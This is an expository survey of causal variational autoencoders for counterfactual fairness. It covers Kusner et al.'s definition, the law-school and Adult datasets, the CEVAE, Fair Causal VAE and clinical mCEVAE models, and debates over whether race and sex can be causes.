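# Causal variational autoencoders for fairness: separating demographic influence with a predefined causal graph

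## Counterfactual fairness, causal graphs and variational autoencoders

A causal variational autoencoder for fairness is a neural network that learns hidden variables from records about people, guided by a causal graph. The graph, which people draw before training, uses arrows from causes to effects to show which recorded features a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, influences. The network uses the graph to try to separate variation in the data that depends on the attribute from variation that does not. A university or a welfare office can then base its predictions on the variation that does not depend on the attribute, or use the model to correct for the attribute's influence.

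These models combine a fairness criterion with a method for inferring unrecorded quantities from large datasets. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. The inference method comes from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), which does not address fairness.

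### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Removing race or sex from the data, an approach Kusner and colleagues call *fairness through unawareness*, may not stop a model from using it, because other columns often stand in for the missing one. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, cite the zip code as a proxy for race. An analyst could also delete every column that correlates with the attribute, but Le Quy and colleagues warn that this may leave little of use for the prediction. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) keeps the protected attributes in its data, partly because removing them rarely prevents discrimination by proxy.

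Deletion can even introduce unfairness into data that had none. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars, X. Members of one racial group, A, like red cars more than others do but drive no more aggressively. Suppose the relations are linear:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU

If the insurer deletes race and regresses accidents on car colour alone, the prediction is a multiple of X, which contains αA, so the group that likes red cars pays more for the same driving. If the insurer regresses accidents on both colour and race, the prediction is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. The race term cancels the effect of race on colour, so the price depends only on driving.

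Putting the attribute back does not always solve the problem, though. In another of their examples, a university predicts success after graduation, and discrimination affects careers directly, so success depends on both talent U and the attribute A, with Y = γU + ηA. A regression on both observed columns reproduces the effect of discrimination as well as that of talent. The university needs U itself, but nobody recorded it, and inferring it requires assumptions about how the data were generated.

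### Structural causal models

Researchers usually write such assumptions as a structural causal model, which Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, trace to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of recorded variables, background variables whose causes lie outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one equation for each recorded variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and from background variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. Here the graph has no cycles, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

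A feature is a *descendant* of the sensitive attribute if a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to the feature, directly or through other variables. Every other feature is a *non-descendant*. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, give the example of a woman who went to a women-only school. Had she been a man, she would have gone to a different school but been born in the same year, so school is a descendant of gender and birth year is not. Birth year remains a non-descendant even if the women in a dataset happen to be older than the men, because two variables can be correlated without either causing the other. The correlation may come from a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded common cause of two variables, which Carey and Wu draw as a dashed line with an arrowhead at each end.

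To work out what would happen under a different value of A, an analyst replaces the equation that produced A with the new value and recomputes everything downstream. Pearl calls this an intervention. Some critics doubt that intervening on race or sex makes sense, since no experimenter can assign them. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, some of which are feasible. For example, employers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race a recruiter perceives. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves whoever draws the graph to decide which changes to include.

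### The definition and the non-descendant lemma

Let Ŷ be the prediction, and let Ŷ(A←a′) be the prediction that a person would receive if an intervention set A to a′. The predictor is counterfactually fair, in the definition that Kusner and colleagues give, if for every set of features x and every attribute value a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and for every value a′ that the attribute can take. Both sides condition on the same real person, with features x and attribute a. Only the imagined value of the attribute differs, together with everything it causes. The probabilities are there because x and a may not pin down the person's background variables exactly.

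Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals. A rule that harmed half the members of a group because of their race and favoured the other half could leave the group's average unchanged, but it would still violate the definition. The definition does not require accuracy, so a predictor that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it.

Kusner and colleagues derive a lemma from the definition: *a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of A.* An intervention on A changes only the descendants of A, so the non-descendants have the same distribution in the real and the imagined world, and so does anything a predictor computes from them. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a predictor may also use descendants if their dependence on A cancels out overall, as in the insurer's regression on colour and race. In general, however, the dependence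 will not cancel out.

Taken literally, the recipe often leaves nothing to work with. Few recorded facts about a person's education or income are plausibly untouched by race and sex. But background variables count as non-descendants too, since no recorded variable causes them. Kusner and colleagues accordingly describe three levels of modelling:

- At Level 1 the predictor uses only recorded non-descendants, which requires a partial causal ordering and no further causal assumptions.
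- At Level 2 the modeller postulates latent variables, such as ability, that influence the recorded features with some randomness, and predicts from what the data reveal about them.
- At Level 3 every equation is deterministic once the background variables are fixed, so that the leftover error in each equation becomes an input to the predictor.

Variational autoencoders fit most naturally at Level 2. If some causal paths from the attribute to the decision seem legitimate, a weaker path-specific criterion requires blocking only the unfair ones.

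### One test score in two worlds

Suppose a test score follows the equation

X = 50 + 10A + K

where K is background ability and A is 0 or 1. A person with A = 0 scores 55. What would this person have scored with A = 1? Pearl's method takes three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background variable from the evidence. Since 55 = 50 + 0 + K, ability is K = 5.
2. **Action.** Replace the real value of the attribute with A = 1.
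3. **Prediction.** Recompute the score with the same ability: 50 + 10 + 5 = 65.

A college that admits everyone with a score of at least 60 rejects this person in the real world but admits the same person in the imagined one, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. A college that bases admission on K makes the same decision in both worlds, because K is 5 in both.

The rule based on K can rank two applicants differently even when their scores are identical. If two people both score 65, one with A = 1 and one with A = 0, their abilities are 5 and 15, so the college ranks the person with A = 0 higher. Under the equation this is right, because ten points of the other person's score come from group membership. Anyone who rejects the equation will see it as unequal treatment.

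*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), by a co-author of the 2017 paper, points out that the error term in an additive equation like this one (here K) has the same value in every possible world. A person who is 5 points above the average for A = 0 must then be exactly 5 points above the average for A = 1. Suppose instead that the two scores are normally distributed with equal spread, have averages of 50 and 60, and have correlation ρ across worlds. The additive equation fixes ρ at 1, which gives this person a counterfactual score of 60 + 5 = 65. With ρ = 0.5, the expected counterfactual score is 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 62.5, with uncertainty around it. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody sits the test in both worlds. Statisticians say that ρ is not *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data plus the other assumptions would still not determine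 it.

Kusner and colleagues conceded in 2017 that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with interventional data, and wrote that modellers should treat them as provisional conjectures. The arrow from A to X is also an assumption, and without it the score would stay at 55 in both worlds.

### The law-school model

The first application of the idea used a survey by the Law School Admission Council of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. It contains each student's race, sex, grade-point average before law school (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and average grade in the first year (FYA). The task for Kusner and colleagues was to predict FYA without bias by race or sex. They judged that all three academic measures are descendants of race and sex, which ruled out Level 1. At Level 2 they postulated one latent variable, the student's knowledge K, and wrote these equations, with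 R for race and S for sex:

- K ∼ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ∼ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ∼ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- FYA ∼ Normal(w₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

In the causal graph, knowledge (K), race and sex each affect every grade, but race and sex do not affect knowledge. Kusner and colleagues fitted the weights with Stan, a statistical programming language, inferred a distribution of K for each student, and trained a predictor of FYA on K alone. They also built a Level 3 version, in which they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and used the residuals as inputs.

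| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 3 | leftovers of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair, Level 2 | inferred knowledge K | 0.929 |

Predicting from knowledge alone raised the error by about 6% compared with the full model. The Level 3 version lost less accuracy but required stronger assumptions.

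To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues treated the Level 2 model as true, generated students with their real and with altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. When race changed, the predictions of the full model shifted, and those of the unaware model shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted weights for men and women were close (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT). Because the test assumes that the model is right, it shows only how the baselines behave under that assumption, and the fair predictor passes by construction. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this criticism and replied that researchers commonly assess causal methods on simulated data that obey the assumptions. That reply defends the statistical method, but a law school would still need some other reason to believe that knowledge, as the equations define it, is free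 of the influence of race.

Other papers use a different version of the law-school data. Le Quy and colleagues describe one with 20,798 records, dated 1991, in which the task is to predict who passes the bar exam, as about 89% do. Results on "the law-school data" may therefore concern either first-year grades or bar passage.

### How a variational autoencoder replaces the equations

Kusner and colleagues chose every formula in the law-school model, including the Poisson distribution for exam scores. This is manageable for three academic measures, but few modellers could defend a formula for each of dozens of columns about jobs, households and health. A variational autoencoder also generates the features from a latent variable, but uses neural networks to learn the formulas.

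A variational autoencoder has two parts. The *encoder* takes a person's record x and returns a probability distribution q(z | x) over the latent variable z, usually a normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each dimension of z. The *decoder* takes a value of z and returns a distribution p(x | z) over records. The latent variable also has a fixed *prior* distribution p(z), which does not depend on the record and is usually a standard normal like the one for K above.

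Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the real records. That requires summing over every possible z, which is infeasible for a neural network. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), where E averages over values of z drawn from q(z | x)

The term E[log p(x | z)] rewards accurate reconstruction. The program draws z from the encoder's distribution, feeds it to the decoder, and computes how probable the original record is under the decoder's output. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that, for continuous data with normally distributed noise of fixed variance, this amounts to penalising the squared difference between the record and its reconstruction. The other term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how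 far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. This term keeps each person's distribution over z near the prior, which limits how much detail z can store. The gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of z given the record. A higher ELBO therefore means a better fit to the data, a more accurate encoder, or both.

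Training relies on gradients, which cannot pass directly through the random draw in the middle of the calculation. Kingma and Welling therefore write the draw as z = μ + σε, where the encoder outputs μ and σ and the noise ε is sampled separately. Gradients can then pass through μ and σ.

A causal graph enters through the wiring. In Kingma and Welling's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), each network takes the direct causes of a variable as inputs and returns the parameters of that variable's distribution. Whoever draws the graph thus decides which network receives the sensitive attribute. An early fairness model, by Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, feeds the attribute to both the encoder and the decoder. With a for its value, the bound becomes

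log p(x | a) ≥ E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z))

Because the decoder already receives a, the latent variable has less reason to store it.

Kim and colleagues describe the three counterfactual steps in terms of the network: the encoder carries out abduction, the analyst swaps the attribute, and the decoder computes the prediction. For the law-school data, the encoder would turn a student's grades, race and sex into a distribution over z, and the decoder would return the grades that the same z produces under another race. The encoder also handles a new student in a single pass, without new statistical sampling.

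This flexibility makes the latent variable harder to interpret. In the law-school model, K represents knowledge because the modellers specified what it influences and how, whereas z in an autoencoder is whatever helps to reconstruct the records. Silva warns against *reification*, the mistake of treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause, and admits to having made it too. Reconstruction error cannot show whether z is a valid substitute for K, so that judgement still depends on the graph and on the modellers' knowledge of the subject.

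### Two penalties for dependence

Giving the attribute to the decoder does not guarantee that z is free of it. The model's prior treats z and the attribute as independent, but the encoder learns from real data, where the outcome often correlates with the attribute. Louizos and colleagues note that information about the attribute can therefore leak into z. To counter this, designers add an *independence penalty*, a training term that grows with the statistical dependence between z and another variable.

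*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the latent variables of two groups. The program transforms each z into a long list of features ψ(z), averages the list within each group, and takes the squared distance between the averages:

MMD = ‖ average of ψ(z) for A = 0 − average of ψ(z) for A = 1 ‖²

If ψ contained only z, the penalty would match only the group means. With a suitable ψ, such as the features implied by a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy reaches zero in large samples only if the two distributions are identical. Training maximizes the ELBO minus a multiple of this discrepancy.

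*Total correlation* measures the dependence among the components of a latent variable. It is the divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if each varied independently. The exact value is intractable, so Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, estimate it by training a discriminator network to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, in which each component comes from a different record. The less accurately the discriminator separates the two, the lower the estimated total correlation. Fairness models apply the same method to whole blocks of variables, for instance to keep one latent variable independent of the sensitive attribute. Kim and Mnih add that a low value does not show that the model has learned anything, since an encoder that ignores its input and always returns the prior has a total correlation of zero. The penalty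 is therefore informative only alongside a check on reconstruction.

Kusner and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the penalty in the model by Louizos and colleagues. They argue that making the distribution of z similar across groups is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. A sound causal model of how A and the latent variable produce X doesn't need the penalty, and adding the penalty to an unsound model doesn't give it a causal justification.

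### The Adult data and the group measures

Most papers in this field test their models on Adult, a table of census records. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the records come from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated them to a public repository in 1996. Adult has 48,842 records, or 45,222 after cleaning, with columns such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about a quarter do. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) notes that women are under-represented in the data and that being a woman correlates strongly with a lower income. That paper uses sex as the sensitive attribute, whereas Louizos and colleagues use age, so fairness figures for Adult from different papers may not measure the same thing.

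Nobody knows what the people in Adult would have earned had they been of the other sex, so researchers often report measures that compare groups. *Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Papers usually report the difference between the two rates, but the *p%-rule* uses their ratio. Neither calculation needs a causal graph. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) defines a classifier as satisfying the p%-rule if the lower rate divided by the higher rate is at least p/100, which generalises an older 80% rule. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 67%, so the model fails the 80% rule.

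Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that these simple measures can nearly replace the counterfactual one. They claimed that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. They also reported that two simple benchmarks beat three existing counterfactual methods on several datasets. In a 2024 reply, Silva accepted that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest graph, where A causes X with no other complications, but not in graphs that add, for example, features that precede the attribute.

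Silva's counterexample to the converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, also applies to the test score. Suppose a college grades applicants by how far they score above their own group's average. The grades have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. The person who scored 55 is 5 points above their group's average. If the correlation across worlds is 0.5, the same person with A = 1 would be expected to score only 2.5 points above average, so the grade depends on the attribute. A correlation of 1 would remove this dependence, but that is a causal assumption that does not follow from parity.

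Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, have since found a more exact link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. They assume a latent ability that is independent of the sensitive attribute and can be recovered from the features and the attribute. They treat other influences on the features, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, as chance events that are redrawn in the counterfactual. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of equal ability. To check for this parity on Adult, a researcher would first have to infer ability, since the census did not record it.

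## The first models, with one latent variable for everything except the sensitive attribute

The method was first developed to estimate the effect of a medical treatment when something unrecorded influences both the treatment and the patient's health. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder (CEVAE), a network that infers the unrecorded factor as a latent variable. Christos Louizos had also been first author of the Variational Fair Autoencoder two years earlier. Within two years, two other groups had adapted CEVAE to fairness. All three models use a single latent variable to represent whatever the records leave out about a person.

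### Hidden confounders and noisy proxies

Socio-economic status can affect which medication patients have access to, and it also affects their general health. Hospitals do not record it directly, but they may know a patient's income and address, which are noisy measurements of it, or *proxies*. Louizos and colleagues use a small example to show why comparing treated and untreated patients with the same income and address does not fully adjust for socio-economic status.

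Suppose that a hidden factor Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The treatment t and the proxy X each agree with Z in 80% of cases, and the outcome y is 1 exactly when t and Z differ. If everybody took the treatment (t = 1), y would be 1 for the half of the population with Z = 0. Among the people who actually took it, only 20% have y = 1, because 80% of them have Z = 1. Comparing people within each level of the proxy and then averaging gives 28%, which is still far from 50%.

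CEVAE models Z itself. Its causal graph has arrows from Z to the features, the treatment and the outcome, and one from the treatment to the outcome. The encoder infers a distribution over z for each patient, and the model then computes

p(y | x, do(t = 1)) = ∫ p(y | t = 1, z) p(z | x) dz

where do(t = 1) means that an intervention sets the treatment to 1. In words, the model works out which values of z fit the patient's features, predicts the treated outcome for each value, and takes the average. During training the encoder also sees the treatment and the outcome. Nobody knows these for a new patient, so Louizos and colleagues add two auxiliary networks that predict them from the features.

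They prove that the formula gives the right answer if the model has recovered the joint distribution of z, the features, the treatment and the outcome. They do not prove that training will recover that distribution, and *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) notes that work on such models usually does not establish whether the estimated effect would be correct even with unlimited data.

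In one test, Louizos and colleagues used US records of twins born between 1989 and 1991, keeping the 11,984 same-sex pairs in which both twins weighed less than 2 kg. The treatment was being the heavier twin and the outcome was death in the first year, so the records of each pair show what happened both with and without the treatment. Among the lighter twins 18.9% died, compared with 16.4% of the heavier ones. The researchers hid one twin of each pair, choosing which one mainly by the length of the pregnancy, and replaced that length with three noisy copies. As they added noise, CEVAE's predictions for the hidden twin worsened much less than those of logistic regression or a neural network without a latent variable. When the copies were nearly clean, CEVAE had no such advantage, and its estimate of the average effect was slightly worse than those of the other methods.

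### Why CEVAE fails when the treatment is sex

CEVAE's graph has no arrow from the treatment to the features. This is often reasonable in medicine, since a prescription written today cannot change last year's income. But sex and ethnicity precede almost everything in a person's record and may affect it, so a fairness researcher cannot get the counterfactual just by putting the sensitive attribute in the place of the treatment and flipping it.

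Kim and colleagues explain that if the attribute influences the features, the encoder includes that influence in the latent variable z, where it remains when the analyst flips the attribute. Take the test score X = 50 + 10A + K, with background ability K. CEVAE's decoder must reconstruct the score from z alone, so z has to store 10A + K instead of K. For the person with A = 0 and a score of 55, z is 5. After a flip to A = 1, z is still 5 and the decoder still returns 55, although the equation gives 65. A person with A = 1 and a score of 65 likewise keeps the ten points from group membership after a flip to A = 0, and any prediction based on z counts those points as ability.

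Kim and colleagues also point to a weakness in CEVAE's architecture, which has a separate outcome network for each value of the treatment. Each network is trained only on the people who had that value. To generate a counterfactual, the analyst passes one group's latent values to the other group's network, which may have been trained on few values like them.

### The Fair Causal VAE

In *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (2019; preprint 2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues gave the sensitive attribute its own node in the graph. They focus on decisions more than predictions. In one of their examples, A is the majority race of a neighbourhood, T is whether police patrol it on a given day, Y is the number of recorded arrests, and X is a set of statistics about the neighbourhood. Officers can only make arrests where they are present, so a model fitted to the arrest records will send them back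 to the places they already patrol.

Their model, the Fair Causal VAE, has these equations, each with its own random noise ε:

- X = f(Z, A, ε)
- T = f(Z, A, ε)
- Y = f(Z, A, T, ε)

Z and A are independent, even though Z may have to capture factors such as socio-economic status, which differs between racial groups. Madras and colleagues argue that Z can represent the part of socio-economic status that does not depend on A, and that the networks can reconstruct the whole because they receive both Z and A.

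The model estimates three effects for an individual with features x:

- **Treatment on outcome:** E[Y | do(T = 1), x, a] − E[Y | do(T = 0), x, a], which shows which decision would help this individual.
- **Attribute on treatment:** E[T | do(A = 1), x] − E[T | do(A = 0), x], which measures bias in past decisions.
- **Attribute on outcome:** E[Y | do(A = 1), x] − E[Y | do(A = 0), x], where the treatment also changes to what it would have been under each value of A.

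The last two hold x fixed while A changes, even though A influences X in the graph. Statisticians often avoid adjusting for variables affected by the cause they are studying, because this can introduce bias. Madras and colleagues reply that the features serve only as evidence about Z, as in the abduction step of Pearl's method.

The network that predicts the treatment has shared lower layers and then splits into two heads, one for each value of A. The outcome network has four heads, one for each combination of A and T. Only the head that matches a person's actual combination learns from that person's record, so the design keeps the weakness that Kim and colleagues identify in CEVAE. The encoder uses only the features and the attribute, which removes the need for CEVAE's auxiliary networks. Training maximises

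E[log p(x | z, a) + log p(t | z, a) + log p(y | z, a, t)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z))

with z drawn from the encoder. There is no independence penalty, so information about A can still leak into z.

For their experiment, Madras and colleagues adapted data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a US trial that offered child care and home visits to premature infants of low birth weight. The data combine real features with simulated treatments and outcomes, so estimated effects can be compared with the true ones. The sensitive attribute is the mother's race (white or non-white), and the hidden confounder is birth weight. To make the task harder, they also removed the best proxies for birth weight, first head size and then the number of weeks the child was born early.

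Each table cell gives two averages over 500 runs, the first with no proxies removed and the second with two removed. *Error* is the root mean squared error of the estimated individual effects. *Regret* is the loss in average outcome compared with the best possible choice of treatments. The *accuracy gap* is the difference between the racial groups in how often the model picks the best treatment.

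| Model | Error, A on Y | Error, T on Y | Regret | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.28 / 4.30 | 4.51 / 6.03 | 0.37 / 0.81 | 0.042 / 0.062 |
| Four networks, one per combination of A and T | 3.71 / 4.59 | 4.58 / 5.77 | 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.034 / 0.054 |
| CEVAE with A as an ordinary feature | 3.04 / 4.19 | 3.80 / 5.46 | 0.21 / 0.59 | 0.033 / 0.051 |
| Fair Causal VAE | 2.88 / 4.07 | 3.82 / 5.40 | 0.19 / 0.55 | 0.031 / 0.046 |
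| Fair Causal VAE without the arrow from A to X | 2.78 / 3.95 | 3.81 / 5.39 | 0.19 / 0.55 | 0.030 / 0.047 |

With no proxy removed, most of the improvement in regret comes from using a latent variable. With two removed, CEVAE has the same regret (0.59) as the four separate networks, which have no latent variable. Also treating race as a confounder helps only slightly. With two proxies removed, it reduces the error for the effect of A on Y from 4.19 to 4.07, with standard errors of about 0.1 each. Estimates of the effect of A on the treatment hardly differ between models.

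The version without the arrow from A to X did slightly better than the full model, which surprised Madras and colleagues. The simulation may explain this, because changing a mother's race in it adds 6 to the outcome and changes the probability of treatment but leaves every feature the same. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can learn the effects of A on treatments and outcomes, but not whether it can regenerate a person's features under another value of A, which CEVAE fails to do.

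Madras and colleagues also computed how much information each encoder stores in z, and found about one bit more in CEVAE than in either version of the Fair Causal VAE. A binary attribute carries at most one bit, so they suggest that CEVAE encoded some information about the mother's race in z. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show what the extra information is about.

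### A hospital model that makes the groups' latent variables alike

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to hospital records in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. Their graph drops the treatment. A latent variable U and the sensitive attribute A together produce the patient's record X and the outcome Y, and X and Y have no other connection.

To keep U free of A, Pfohl and colleagues add an independence penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure of distance between two distributions. The model minimises

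−E[λ₁ log p(x | u, a) + λ₂ log p(y | u, a)] + λ₃ MMD(q(u), p(u)) + λ₄ Σₖ MMD(q(u | a = k), p(u))

The expectation measures how accurately the model reconstructs the record and the outcome. The λ₃ term compares the distribution of latent values across all patients, q(u), with the prior p(u). It replaces the KL term of the ELBO, because training with the ordinary ELBO can produce a latent variable that contains no information about the patient. The λ₄ term compares the distribution of latent values in each demographic group k with the same prior. If every group matches the prior, the groups also match one another, so u contains no information about group membership. The weights λ₁ to λ₄ were 1,000, 10, 10,000 and 1,000, chosen to give the terms a similar magnitude.

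Unlike Kusner and colleagues, Pfohl and colleagues require equal predictions for a patient and the patient's counterfactual only if both have the same outcome. They call this criterion *individual equalized counterfactual odds*. If changing a patient's sex would change whether the patient dies, the two predictions may differ. Pfohl and colleagues want a model to account for real differences in risk because underestimating a patient's risk can leave a disease untreated, and overestimating it can lead to needless treatment.

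They then train a separate predictor with a loss of three parts:

- its error on real patients
- its error on the counterfactual patients that the autoencoder generates, with weight λ_CF
- the squared difference between the two predictions, measured in log-odds and counted only when the outcomes agree, with weight λ_CLP

The data came from 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital system from 2010 onwards. Each patient had 368,117 yes-or-no features for the diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and procedures on record by the night of admission. One task was to predict a stay of at least seven days, which 20.1% of patients had, and the other was to predict death in hospital, which occurred in 2.3%. Pfohl and colleagues ran each task with race or ethnicity, gender, and age in turn as the sensitive attribute.

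The table shows the results for race and ethnicity. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who did not. The violation is the average of the squared difference that λ_CLP penalises.

| λ_CLP | Long stay: AUC | Long stay: violation | Death: AUC | Death: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
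| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.00111 | 0.820 | 0.00456 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.0000244 | 0.800 | 0.00000122 |

For long stays, enforcing fairness in this sense barely reduced predictive performance beyond a small initial loss, which appears even when λ_CLP is zero. That loss probably occurs because the fair predictor uses u and a, whereas the ordinary network uses the full record. Predictions of death worsened more. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the AUC for death stayed at 0.872 up to λ_CLP = 1, then fell to 0.760 at λ_CLP = 10.

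Without the fairness term, black patients' predicted risk of a long stay fell on average when the model changed their race to any other group, and other patients' risk rose when it changed their race to black. Both comparisons covered only pairs with the same outcome. Modest values of λ_CLP greatly reduced these differences.

However, all these violations come from comparing real patients with patients generated by the autoencoder. Pfohl and colleagues do not guarantee that their model identifies the true effects. They acknowledge that a different model could fit the same records equally well and imply different counterfactuals, so a predictor that passes their test may be unfair in reality.

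The graph is also questionable. When race is the sensitive attribute, the record X includes the patient's age and gender, so the graph has arrows from race to both, although doctors do not believe that race determines a patient's age. Kim and colleagues, who call this model mCEVAE (for "modified CEVAE"), object that its penalty also erases information that merely correlates with the attribute. In their own comparison on the Adult data, however, mCEVAE's estimate of the effect of gender on the probability of a high income (0.148) was closer than CEVAE's (0.095) to what they took to be the true effect (0.194).

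### Can race or sex be a cause?

The Fair Causal VAE and the hospital model both have arrows out of A, and some statisticians deny that such arrows mean anything. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". In Holland's 1986 version, as Madras and colleagues summarise it, only something a person undergoes can be a cause, so an attribute cannot be one. If Holland is right, the graph should have no arrow out of A, and the decoder's output after A is flipped does not describe a possible event.

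Madras and colleagues cite several replies, which have different consequences for the graph. Margaret Marini and Burton Singer argued in 1988 that internal attributes can be causes, as external experiences can. Madras and colleagues agree, and on this view the arrows can stay as they are. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that an effect of race be read as the effect of changing related variables that can be manipulated, and Kusner and colleagues later made a similar proposal. On this reading, the modeller should say which variables the arrow out of A stands for. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of components, some of which an experimenter could change. Taken literally, their proposal would replace the single node A with several nodes, which a model with one binary sensitive variable could not represent.

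According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Judea Pearl, James Heckman and Clark Glymour reject Holland's principle. They hold that something can be a cause even if practical or ethical obstacles prevent anyone from manipulating it, and that it is enough to imagine an intervention that sets the variable. This view supports switching the sensitive attribute in the decoder, but it does not specify which features should change as a result.

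The most widely accepted compromise treats an observer's perception of the sensitive attribute, rather than the attribute itself, as the cause, as in experiments that randomise the names on job applications. This works for an arrow from perceived race to a hiring decision. It is little help with the arrows from A to education, occupation or diagnoses, because a recruiter's belief today cannot have affected where the applicant went to school. A modeller could add the perceptions of teachers, landlords and doctors over a lifetime, but datasets like Adult do not record them.

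### Features that may be part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection about what race and sex are. They argue that many of the features a causal graph shows as effects of sex are *constitutive* of it, meaning that they partly make sex the social category it is. A cause comes before its effect and is separate from it, as a thrown rock is separate from the window it breaks. A constitutive relation is more like that between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up.

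Their main analogy is religion. In a graph with one node for "Catholic" and another for "attends Sunday Mass", it is hard to decide which way the arrow should point. They argue that neither direction works, because being Catholic partly consists in such practices and beliefs. An individual can skip Mass and still be Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, Catholicism would no longer be the same thing, and nobody could assume that being Catholic would still have the same effects.

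Causal graphs assume *modularity*, which means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism and changing one leaves the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another path that runs through the choice of department. To isolate the direct arrow, an analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that mathematics is "a male-y thing". They argue that who studies it is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society, so without this pattern sex would mean something else.

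They support the claim with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes acts irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but this is not discrimination in the sense that rejecting women is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. They would acquire one if society steered people who have them away from mathematics and into the humanities. The wrongness of the direct arrow from sex to admission therefore depends on social patterns that the graph treats as separate effects. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, applies the same criticism to Pearl's test for employment discrimination, which is based on what the employer would have done if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. The post objects that such a test reduces race to something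 like skin colour.

If the argument is right, the decoder p(x | u, a) misrepresents the features that belong to the category. It generates a person's occupation or school from u and a, as if a were a separate input, when a partly consists of such features. Neither "descendant" nor "non-descendant" fits them.

Modularity matters most for path-specific methods, like Pearl's direct effect, which change a person's sex while holding some of its supposed effects fixed. Counterfactual fairness changes all the descendants along with the attribute, so it does not have to change one without the other. It also imagines one person in another group while society otherwise stays the same, which need not change what the group means. It still requires that the attribute A be distinct from its descendants and that their equations still hold after the change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also reject the first requirement.

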